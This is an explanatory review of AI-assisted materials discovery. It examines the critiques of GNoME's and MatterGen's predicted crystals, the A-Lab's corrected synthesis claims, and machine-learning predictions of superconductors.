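Swapping similar ions in known crystals, a simpler technique that chemists have used for decades, produces stable compounds more often than the generative model MatterGen. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) calculated the energies of 500 new candidates from each of several methods. Ion swapping gave stable compounds 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for MatterGen, or 5.4 per cent with more training data. But ion swapping can only reuse known structures,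 and the generative models were better at proposing new ones. Staying close to what chemists already know is the safest way to find a stable compound, but it makes the compound less likely to be very new.

### Novelty, credibility and utility

The most detailed criticism of GNoME's list came in April 2024 from Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* argues that a useful prediction should be novel, credible and supported by some evidence of utility. A novel compound is more than a trivial extension of a known one, and a credible compound is one a chemist could expect to make. Utility is required because in their field a compound is called a "material" only when it can do something. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

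In one test of novelty, ten entries were picked at random from the 384,870 that DeepMind had released as stable, and all ten were traced to structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). One of them was Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11. Hafnium, niobium and zirconium are similar enough to share positions in a crystal, and counting all three as zirconium reduces the formula to Zr4Ir2N, a compound chemists described in 1967.

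Ten entries are a small sample. DeepMind had counted more than 45,500 new structure types, equal to about 12 per cent of its stable crystals. If 12 per cent of the entries had a new structure, there would be more than a one in four chance that ten random picks included none of them. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. Their sample is much stronger evidence that most entries reuse known structures than that all do.

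They found entries that break the usual rules of chemical bonding. TbSmF30 has thirty fluorine atoms for two metal atoms, with many of the fluorines paired as F2 molecules. Robert Palgrave of University College London told 404 Media that most high-school students could see that another prediction, H2O11, looked wrong (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). DeepMind at first required its partial swaps of elements to keep the electric charges balanced, but dropped that requirement to get more candidates. It also adjusted the method to stop favouring common elements, which may help explain why about 11 per cent of the list contains promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium, all highly radioactive and most very scarce.

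To show that some of their crystals might be useful, Merchant and colleagues had pointed to 528 promising lithium conductors for solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the examples contained elements such as tellurium and iodine. These elements let lithium move easily, but the resulting compounds tend to break down at the voltages inside a battery. Nobody had measured any useful property in the listed crystals, so Cheetham and Seshadri argued that the paper reported proposed compounds, not new materials.

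DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It said that GNoME had produced orders of magnitude more candidate materials than were previously known, that scientists had independently made hundreds of them, and that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. The methods section supports the last point, because GNoME's swaps had to produce a formula absent from the two main databases. The search was for new compositions, and by that standard it succeeded. The claim that it expanded the "stable materials known to humanity" tenfold is harder to defend, because it counts calculated materials as known ones.

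Cheetham and Seshadri also found GNoME's overall compositions believable and thought its underlying approach sound. They mainly wanted better filtering, with more knowledge of chemistry built in.

### Disorder

The most common fault they found was assigning nearly interchangeable elements to separate positions in the crystal, as GNoME's TbSmSeO2 does with terbium and samarium. The two ions have the same charge and differ in size by about 4 per cent, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. The result would be a blend with the structure of La2SeO2, which chemists have known since 1960.

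DFT misses this because it normally describes a crystal at absolute zero, where the lowest energy wins. At the temperature of a furnace, randomness also counts. For two elements mixed in equal amounts, it lowers the free energy by

*k*T ln 2 per mixed atom,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to 0.076 electronvolts. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO2 can mix, so the benefit averages 0.030 electronvolts per atom of the crystal. The ordered version would need an energy advantage larger than that to win, which is very unlikely for two ions so alike. The benefit of mixing shrinks as the crystal cools, but by then the atoms can hardly move, so the mixture tends to stay as it is.

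Disorder affects the count as well as the individual predictions. Terbium and samarium can mix in any proportion, and a program that models only ordered crystals can count a single blend as many compounds, one for each ratio and pattern. Each pattern also has less symmetry than the blend and may look like a new structure type, which casts some doubt on the figure of 45,500. The four most common types of symmetry in DeepMind's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they cover about a third of the entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures.

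To estimate how widespread the problem is, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained machine-learning models on the ICSD to recognise compounds that are likely to be disordered. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (Cavignac and colleagues, 2025) gives their estimates of the share of such compounds as 80 to 84 per cent for GNoME and 25 to 31 per cent for the Materials Project. GNoME has more compounds with four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder, but Cavignac and colleagues still found a strong bias when they compared only three-element compounds.

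These percentages are predictions from chemical formulas, and nobody has made the crystals to check. A cruder method supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) looked at 55,619 four-element GNoME crystals that its own model had classed as possible to make. Of these, 81 per cent contained at least three metals, compared with 23 per cent of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. Most of the GNoME crystals with three or more metals included two of similar size, which is one of the conditions for mixing.

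*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found a recorded disordered counterpart for only 0.73 per cent of the GNoME crystals it sampled. This figure is much lower than the estimate but does not contradict it, because it is a lower bound. The method finds a counterpart only if somebody has already made it and entered it in a database, and GNoME's combinations of elements are mostly unexplored.

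Merchant and colleagues had listed configurational entropy, the effect behind this mixing, among the open problems, but did not say that it might affect most of the list. A disordered compound can still be new and valuable. In the first cuprate superconductor, for instance, barium and lanthanum share the same positions. But the estimate undermines the claim that GNoME's list gives the correct structure of 381,000 separate compounds.

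### Duplicates and the calls for retraction

Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, has criticized the list on different grounds. A crystal repeats endlessly, so a file can describe it by any of infinitely many repeating units, and two files for the same crystal may look completely different. Kurlin's group compares the distances between atoms, which are the same whichever unit is chosen.

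*Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025), in Chemical & Engineering News, reported that the group had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one set of four in GNoME's stable list. More than 10 per cent of the crystals might also be near-duplicates of existing ones, often with an atom or two replaced. Kurlin's colleague Daniel Widdowson said that near-duplicates were to be expected from a program that swaps elements. Exact duplicates are harder to explain, because the DFT step should have shifted the atoms slightly after each swap.

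Removing the exact duplicates would shorten the list by only about 1,300 entries, or 0.3 per cent, though they are evidence of poor checking. There are far more near-duplicates, but many of them could be different compounds with almost the same geometry. DeepMind's answer is that it reused known structures by design, which explains the near-duplicates better than the exact copies.

Other databases contain duplicates too. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025) counted about 4,700 within the Materials Project. In *Duplicate Dilemma*, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues counted 8,343 near-duplicates in the Cambridge Structural Database, which they help to run. They point out that an experimental database should contain some, because scientists measure the same compound more than once. That reason doesn't apply to a list of new predictions.

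By December 2025 critics were calling for *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper. In April 2026 Kurlin's *Duplicate dilemma* mentioned calls for retraction and described several retractions and corrections of other crystallography papers, but no retraction or correction of the GNoME paper. Kurlin repeated the criticism that July in a talk, *Data Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (2026). DeepMind said in April 2024, well before the article on duplicates, that it stood by the paper.

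Duplicates alone seem a weak reason to retract the GNoME paper, since a correction could remove them and leave the main results almost unchanged. A stronger complaint is that the paper calls its predicted crystals discoveries, but journals normally retract papers for unreliable findings, and GNoME's calculations have largely held up.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft went further than DeepMind by having one of its predicted crystals made. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target levels of stiffness. Software filters reduced these to 75, and experts chose four of them to make. One attempt succeeded, producing a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr2O6.

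MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but tantalum and chromium shared the same positions in the sample, which Zeni and colleagues acknowledged was a disordered version of the prediction. Four measurements of the sample's bulk modulus averaged 158 GPa, 21 per cent below the target of 200 GPa, and the highest was 169 GPa. Zeni and colleagues took the highest as their best estimate because the powder was probably not fully compacted, and so reported a result within 20 per cent of the target.

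Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was a known compound. Chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure a year later. The old and new descriptions look different only because they start from different points in the crystal, and turning one by 90 degrees makes them coincide.

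Juelsholt also reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data. The published analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate of the proportions of the metals. When Juelsholt included realistic vibrations, the fit improved and the metals came out as 43 per cent tantalum and 57 per cent chromium. MatterGen's formula requires 33 per cent tantalum and 67 per cent chromium, so the sample was closer to the known 50–50 compound. That compound has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than Microsoft's measurement.

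Microsoft had taken more care over disorder than DeepMind. Its novelty test included 117,652 disordered structures from the ICSD and used a program designed to match them with ordered predictions. The 1972 structure was among those checked, but the program did not find the match. Juelsholt attributes this to different choices of repeating unit, though the different ratio of metals may also have contributed.

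Nobody had reported the exact ratio that MatterGen proposed, but tantalum and chromium form this type of oxide over a wide range of ratios. Choosing another ratio within a known range is a very weak form of discovery unless that ratio has a special property. Juelsholt's 43–57 ratio is uncertain, because the analysis needed a correction that depends on the instrument, which Microsoft had not described. Measuring the sample again would settle the ratio. Whatever the result, TaCr2O6 is poor evidence that MatterGen can design new materials. The model also rediscovered more than 2,000 experimental structures that were missing from its training data, which is better evidence that it can generate realistic ones.

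### New compositions and new structures

DeepMind and its critics often meant different things by "new". *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings. A compound has compositional novelty if nobody has reported its formula, even if its atoms are arranged in a familiar way. It has structural novelty if no known structure type is an adequate precedent for the arrangement.

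In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a public set of 5,000 GNoME crystals with real crystals. They arranged 167,500 ICSD entries by structural similarity and grouped them into families. They then measured how often the predicted crystals fell inside families that existed by a certain year, and how often real crystals discovered after that year did.

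On composition, the overlap depends on how strictly one defines a match:

| What the GNoME crystal shares with an experimental record since 1980 | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|
| The exact formula | 0.0% |
| The same set of elements, in any ratio | 3.6% |
| The same type of ratio, such as A2BC4, with any elements | 76.8% |

GNoME mostly puts unfamiliar combinations of elements into familiar proportions. Its compositions are new, which confirms DeepMind's claim about what it was searching for. Because the combinations are new, a chemist trying to make one would rarely find a recipe for anything with the same elements.

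With 2010 as the dividing line, 36.4 per cent of the GNoME crystals fell inside an existing structural family, compared with 60.6 per cent of the real crystals reported later. This is compatible with Cheetham and Seshadri's finding of a known structure behind all ten of their entries, because a crystal counts as outside a family if it is further from the family's centre than most members are. Nearly 40 per cent of the real crystals also fell outside the existing families, although truly new structure types are much rarer than that.

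Predicted crystals in the Materials Project, most of which come from older methods, fell inside existing families 35.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as GNoME's, so AI was not the reason for the gap. MatterGen's rate was closer to that of real crystals, about 13 percentage points below it. DeepMind chose the 5,000 GNoME crystals from a much larger list and has not fully explained how, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

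Zhang and colleagues, at Princeton and elsewhere, tested structural novelty with a single hard case. While exploring compounds of rare earths, nickel and tin in the laboratory, they found that GdNiSn4 has a structure type nobody had reported. It consists of two kinds of slab, both known from other compounds, stacked alternately with a sideways shift. LuNiSn4 has the same structure, but an earlier study had described that structure incorrectly, and the error had spread to the Materials Project.

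MatterGen generated 10,000 crystals from each compound's formula, and none matched the real structure. DiffCSP++, a relative of DiffCSP, was given much more information: the symmetry of the real crystal and the kinds of position each element occupies. Its 10,000 attempts per compound also produced no match at the normal tolerance. A looser tolerance gave 6 near-matches for GdNiSn4 and 13 for LuNiSn4.

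DFT placed GdNiSn4 on the hull and LuNiSn4 only 3 meV per atom above it, and it gave the real structure a lower energy than the mistaken one in every comparison. So the models failed at proposing the crystal, which comes before any calculation of stability.

The test was demanding. The repeating unit has 48 atoms, well above the 20-atom limit in Microsoft's training data, so the team had to use versions of the models trained on larger crystals. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* also reports that MatterGen becomes unreliable above 20 atoms. The Princeton team did not let the generated atoms settle into a lower-energy arrangement before comparing them, a step that might have turned some near-matches into matches. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not prove the models could never find the structure. It does suggest that they are unlikely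 to find large structures of this kind unless someone teaches them how known slabs can fit together.

### What chemists get when they try to make predictions

The way to test a list is to try to make every compound in a sample from it. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, did this for 34 compounds at the University of Florida. The team included James Hamlin, who had helped expose Ranga Dias's work, and Peter Hirschfeld. They took their targets from the Materials Project and two similar databases, not from GNoME, and chose compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

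| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same formula | 2 |
| A disordered crystal | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not fully identify | 4 |

Chemists had already reported two of the six successes, and a third was a nearly ordered member of a known series. The other three, GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si, were new and had the predicted structure. YCoSi3, one of the compounds whose structure differed from the prediction, also had an arrangement that nobody had reported for it.

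Three out of 34 is not a general success rate for predicted crystals, because the team used one quick method, and a compound that does not form from a melt may form in some other way. Di Gianluca and colleagues review other groups' results, which vary widely. One team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all with the right structure and a new formula, but it had stayed within a single family of compounds whose chemistry was well understood. Another tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none of them. A third made 7 of 16 targets from a database, but said that chemists had already reported six of the seven.

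The Florida results are also a small test of the disorder estimate. Di Gianluca and colleagues used the model from Jakob and colleagues to calculate how likely each of their targets was to be disordered. All six that formed a predicted stable structure had a probability of 0.20 or less. Of the ten that formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal, nine had a probability above 0.5. The team had used the model to choose some of its targets, but not the three new compounds. If it had skipped every target with a probability above 0.5, it would have avoided at least 14 of the 34 attempts without losing any of its successes.

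## The A-Lab: a robot laboratory and its corrected results

The Florida chemists made their 34 targets by hand. In 2023 a team at Berkeley Lab had run a larger test of the same kind with robots, in an automated laboratory for inorganic powders called the A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team used DeepMind's list only to check their stability. But the paper seemed to answer the main doubt about GNoME, that nobody had made the crystals, because *Nature* printed it directly after the GNoME paper and two of the GNoME researchers were co-authors.

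### How the laboratory works

The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes how the team chose its targets. The team began with compounds that existed only as calculations and lay on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. It removed those with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any whose formula appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes taken from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to be stable in air. The final targets were those whose ingredients were easy to get.

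For each target, software proposed up to five recipes by analogy. It had learnt from 33,343 published procedures which compounds resemble one another, and it adapted the ingredients used for the closest match. For the magnesium nickel phosphate MgNi(PO3)4, the closest match was a barium magnesium phosphate. The software kept its magnesium oxide and phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature.

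Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them in ethanol, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. People refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns.

A neural network compared each X-ray diffraction (XRD) pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. A second program fitted the pattern in detail to estimate how much of each compound was present. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab moved on to another target.

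When the first recipes fell short, another program searched for a better route. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe2P2O9, the first recipes produced two simpler phosphates, and the reaction then stalled because turning those into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The program tried other ingredients, which formed a different intermediate compound. The last step from that compound released 77 meV per atom, and the yield reached 75 per cent. Such searches improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all in the first attempts.

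### How a good fit can support the wrong structure

The detailed fitting is called Rietveld refinement, after the Dutch crystallographer Hugo Rietveld. The user proposes a crystal structure, or a mixture of several. The program calculates the pattern that this mixture should give, then adjusts the size of each crystal's repeating unit, the proportions of the ingredients and the width of the peaks until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The usual score is

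*R*wp = √[ Σ *w*(*y*measured − *y*calculated)² / Σ *w y*measured² ],

where *y* is the X-ray intensity at each angle and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. A lower score means a closer fit.

The score rates only the structures in the model, and a structure that nobody tried might fit just as well. The score can also penalise a slightly wrong peak shape as heavily as a missing peak, although a missing peak may mean that the whole model is wrong.

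The A-Lab's refinement program had learnt by trial and error, with rewards for lowering this score. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in the article's supplement that they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That was little training for a program that would be used on dozens of complicated targets.

The main critique of the A-Lab came from a group led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave, the University College London chemist who had also criticised GNoME. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), re-examined compounds including Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. In the predicted crystal, tin and antimony occupy separate positions. In 1986 chemists had reported a compound with the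 same proportions of elements, usually written Pb2SnSbO6.5, in which tin and antimony share positions at random.

X-rays scatter off electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. If tin and antimony occupied separate positions, the pattern should have a few extra peaks, but these would be very weak. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns with and without this separation and found them almost identical. They then fitted the A-Lab's data well using the known compound and some tin oxide, so the A-Lab's own good fit was not evidence for the predicted arrangement. The known compound belongs to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in versions containing tin.

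In other cases the pattern can tell the two arrangements apart. The predicted form of Mg3NiO4, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, should give a peak near 21 degrees, and the sample's pattern has none there. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms along each edge in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. In a random blend of the two oxides the length changes roughly in proportion to the nickel, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms is about

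(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the quarter that the formula requires. The sample had the right composition but not the predicted structure. It was a member of a series of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had studied for many years.

### The critique of the 2023 paper

Leeman and colleagues reviewed all 43 compounds that the Berkeley team said it had made, including two that people had finished by hand. They focused on the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder, and found four kinds of error.

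| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Thirty-five samples had at least one problem, and many had more than one. The exception was CaFe2P2O9, the phosphate that the A-Lab had made by changing its route. Mineralogists had described it as a natural mineral in 2023, so even that compound was not new by the time the paper appeared.

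The critics argued that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, all of which others had already reported. For the rest, they said, known compounds explained the data at least as well, or the fits were too poor to show anything. Anyone claiming a new material has to rule out known ones first, so the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The critique is strongest on novelty, where a single earlier report is enough to refute a claim. It is less secure on what the samples contained, because the critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. They did full refinements for only some of the samples, suggested tentative matches for others, and said that their fits were not definitive.

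Palgrave first raised the problems on social media within days of publication. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. He had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment in automation, but it does not support the claim of 41 new compounds, which depends on what the samples were, no matter who analysed them. The team also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues answered that, in that case, the words "novel materials" in the paper's title and abstract were highly misleading.

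Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who took no part in either study, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication. But she said the software had not accounted for elements substituting for one another in a crystal, and so had misidentified variants of one compound as new compounds.

### The correction of January 2026

In January 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The team had refined the diffraction patterns again by hand, and independent reviewers had assessed the results.

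| | 2023 paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The team removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had mistakenly included it in the training data, leaving 40 reported successes. The new analysis confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of them but was inconclusive for the other four, because XRD alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds.

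These numbers are easy to misreport. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, gives a "12 percent rate of misattribution", which matches all five removed compounds out of 41. But the notice calls four of those inconclusive, not wrong, and the fifth was removed for a different reason. In the PubMed Central copy, the corrected article's summary line still describes 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

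According to the notice, the original claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation". The team now says that "novel" meant only that the materials were new to its prediction platform, whether or not they were new to other scientists. This is hard to accept, because the team wrote in 2023 that all the targets were new to the laboratory, and then added that, to the best of its knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The second statement was about the scientific literature, and it has not held up. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets.

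The A-Lab did better on the targets in that list that had an earlier report. The supplement counts 6 of those 44 as failed, compared with 9 of the 13 without one. Compounds that no one has reported may be harder to make, and some may not exist. The numbers are small, but the gap is wide enough that 63 per cent is probably too optimistic a forecast for predicted crystals with no known related compounds.

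The best candidates for a real discovery are the remaining four of those 13: CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. Leeman and colleagues thought the published fits for the last three were too poor to count as evidence. CaNi(PO3)4 should have almost the same XRD pattern as a known nickel phosphate, so XRD alone is unlikely to show whether the sample contained calcium in the right place.

### What the team accepted

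The correction accepts most of the criticism about novelty. The corrected article also says that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, and that many of the successful samples contain prominent by-products.

Szymanski and colleagues do not accept that the A-Lab failed to make most of its targets. They say that the data for each of the 36 successes can be fitted satisfactorily only if the model includes the target. The critics had said that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds could support the opposite conclusion.

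Much of this conflict is about what counts as the target. The corrected article counts a sample as a success if it contains the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that rule, a sample with tin and antimony randomly mixed is a success, but Leeman and colleagues consider it a compound known since the 1980s. The two sides may well agree about what was in many of these samples. The critics have good reason to insist on the difference, because disorder can change a crystal's magnetic and electrical behaviour, and a property calculated for the ordered version may not apply to the powder produced.

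The dispute over the samples with poor fits is about facts. The 2026 analysis is the better evidence on them, because the team had the original data and outside reviewers checked its work. But it relied on the same diffraction patterns as before. Leeman and colleagues had asked for direct measurements of composition, which could show, for example, whether a crystal contains both of two similar metals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a November 2026 review, likewise calls for independent measurements wherever diffraction is ambiguous, and for separate counts of attempted, reported and confirmed compounds.

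The A-Lab's best remaining claim is about planning. Its software had no recipe for any of the 57 targets, yet the laboratory made 36 of them, about two a day, and 30 of those came from recipes the software had worked out by analogy. This is a fair test even if a chemist had already made the compound, as long as the software had not seen a recipe for it. Zn2Cr3FeO8 was excluded because the software had.

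### Later work at the A-Lab

The group has since replaced its method of reading diffraction patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries many combinations of known structures, refines each promising one and reports all that fit well instead of a single answer. If a chemist hopes to have made a new blend of two compounds, the program also tests whether a plain mixture of the two would explain the pattern.

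Dara's first choice accounted for every peak in the patterns of 15 out of 20 A-Lab reaction products. A human expert did so for 16, and a widely used commercial program for 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the comparison is not fully independent. An answer can also account for every peak and still be wrong. Fei and colleagues say that Dara is not meant to work out which atoms share a position, so an expert is still needed for that question, which is behind most of the critics' objections.

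The group now has people check the results. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *The Precursor Genome*, used the A-Lab to react every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, a total of 1,035 reactions. Dara analysed the patterns, then two experts independently scored each of the 1,351 scans, and a third decided when they disagreed. The team published the raw patterns and included the failed reactions, so a critic would no longer have to trace curves from a graph. The paper presents the results as data for predicting reactions, not as new materials. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes the same routine, with experts redoing the refinement by hand whenever they disagree with Dara.

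Other projects use the robots to improve particular kinds of material. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes a search for better ion-conducting ceramics. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled chamber, for lithium compounds that air would spoil.

Checking the 1,351 scans by hand took more than 2,700 expert judgements, two for each scan, even though each reaction used only two ingredients. Leeman and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to do the analysis.

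## Superconductors proposed by AI, and the few that have been made

The A-Lab team needed to know only which compounds were in each powder to judge its robots. Researchers looking for superconductors must also predict a property, then cool the sample and measure it. By December 2026, a handful of superconductors that AI had helped choose had been made and measured. All have a Tc below 7 K, compared with roughly 9 K for the niobium–titanium wire in hospital scanners.

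### How theorists calculate a critical temperature

In a conventional superconductor, a passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly closer. The atoms are heavy and move back slowly, so a region of extra positive charge remains after the electron has passed and attracts a second electron. The strength of this effect is called the electron–phonon coupling, λ (a phonon is a unit of crystal vibration).

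To calculate λ, theorists first use DFT to work out the crystal's electronic structure. They then calculate how the atoms vibrate and how strongly each vibration scatters the electrons that carry current. Adding up these contributions, with slow vibrations counting for more than fast ones, gives λ. The Tc then follows from a formula that William McMillan published in 1968 and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes revised in 1975:

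Tc = (ωlog / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)) ]

Here ωlog is an average vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, and μ* is the Coulomb term, which represents the electrons' remaining repulsion for one another. For a typical phonon temperature of 300 K, a coupling of 1.0 and a Coulomb term of 0.1,

Tc = 250 × exp(−2.08 / 0.838) ≈ 21 K.

Lowering the coupling to 0.8 gives about 14 K, so a fifth less coupling costs a third of the critical temperature.

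The Coulomb term is hard to calculate, so researchers usually pick a value. Winiarski and colleagues give its usual range as 0.10 to 0.15. Raising it from the bottom of that range to the top lowers the Tc in the example from 21 K to 16 K. If the coupling is only 0.5, the same change lowers Tc from 3.6 K to 1.5 K. Predictions for weakly coupled superconductors can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

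A crystal that is about to rearrange itself vibrates very slowly in some directions, which raises λ and therefore the calculated Tc. A search for the highest calculated Tc thus tends to turn up crystals that are barely stable or unstable.

The formula does not cover the cuprates, because it assumes that vibrations bind the electrons into pairs and that one small number can represent the repulsion between electrons. In cuprates the repulsion is so strong that the undoped compounds are insulators. Ordinary DFT wrongly describes them as metals, as it does LK-99, so the calculation is already wrong before the formula is applied. An AI model trained on calculated critical temperatures has the same limitation.

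Models can also learn from measured critical temperatures (Tc) without calculating the underlying physics. In *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors*, Gashmard, Shakeripour and Alaei (2025) trained models on the chemical formulas of known superconductors with a Tc of up to 88 K, then tested them on 651 with a higher Tc. By their measure, the best neural network succeeded on 81 per cent and the best traditional method on 26 per cent. But most known superconductors above 88 K are cuprates, and many of their close relatives have a lower Tc, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar chemistry. The models also predicted that 24 plutonium compounds would have a Tc above 50 K at ambient pressure. The highest Tc measured in a plutonium superconductor is about 18 K, in PuCoGa5.

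Models can also give very different predictions for the same crystal. *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) lists predictions for Th3ScH15, a hydride of thorium and scandium. Four versions of language models predicted a Tc of 100 to 110 K, while two machine-learning models of a more conventional kind predicted about 31 K.

### Why screening produces false positives

Superconductors with a useful Tc are rare among crystals, so even a good model can produce a list made up mostly of mistakes. Suppose that 1 per cent of crystals qualify, and that a model catches 95 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. These figures are assumed, to show the arithmetic. Out of 10,000 crystals:

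- 100 qualify, and the model flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 do not qualify, and the model flags 198 of them.

About a third of the hits are real (95 of 293). If only 0.1 per cent of crystals qualified, fewer than one hit in twenty would be real, even though the model would be no worse.

A real search gave a result close to the first example. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate the Tc of about 72,000 crystals from two databases. The model predicted a Tc above 4 K for 1,524 of them. The team then searched the literature and could establish whether 543 of these were superconductors. Of those, 158 were and 385 were not, a success rate of 29 per cent.

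The rate for the other 981 could be higher or lower, because chemists do not test crystals at random. The model was still useful for ranking. Of the crystals with a verdict, 72 per cent of those with a predicted Tc above 15 K were superconductors, compared with 16 per cent of those in the lowest group.

False positives also help explain why measured values tend to fall below predictions. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and researchers who pick the highest will mostly pick those that are too high.

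### The kagome compounds

The two superconductors that Aalto University announced in June 2026 are YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2, borides of ruthenium with yttrium or lutetium. Their ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at the corners. Theorists were interested in this family because one member, LaRu3Si2, superconducts at about 7 K. *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2* (2025) describes a screen of the whole family, sped up by machine learning. The screen found 3,063 stable compounds and predicted a Tc above 1 K for 428 of them, with a maximum of 15 K.

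For *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025), Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues made each compound by melting its elements together with an electric arc, then ran three kinds of test on it.

| | YRu3B2 | LuRu3B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in heat capacity | 0.81 K | 0.95 K |
| Resistance reaches zero | 0.84 K | 1.04 K |
| Magnetic signal appears, in a weak field | 0.70 K | 0.93 K |
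| Calculated Tc | 1.88 K | 3.27 K |

A magnetic field lowered the transition, and nearly all of each sample superconducted, so the evidence is strong.

The calculated values were two to three times too high, and the paper's introduction appears to assign them to the wrong compounds. Albu Mustaf and colleagues had set the Coulomb term at 0.10. Matching the measurements would require about 0.14 for the yttrium compound and 0.17 for the lutetium one, which is outside the usual range.

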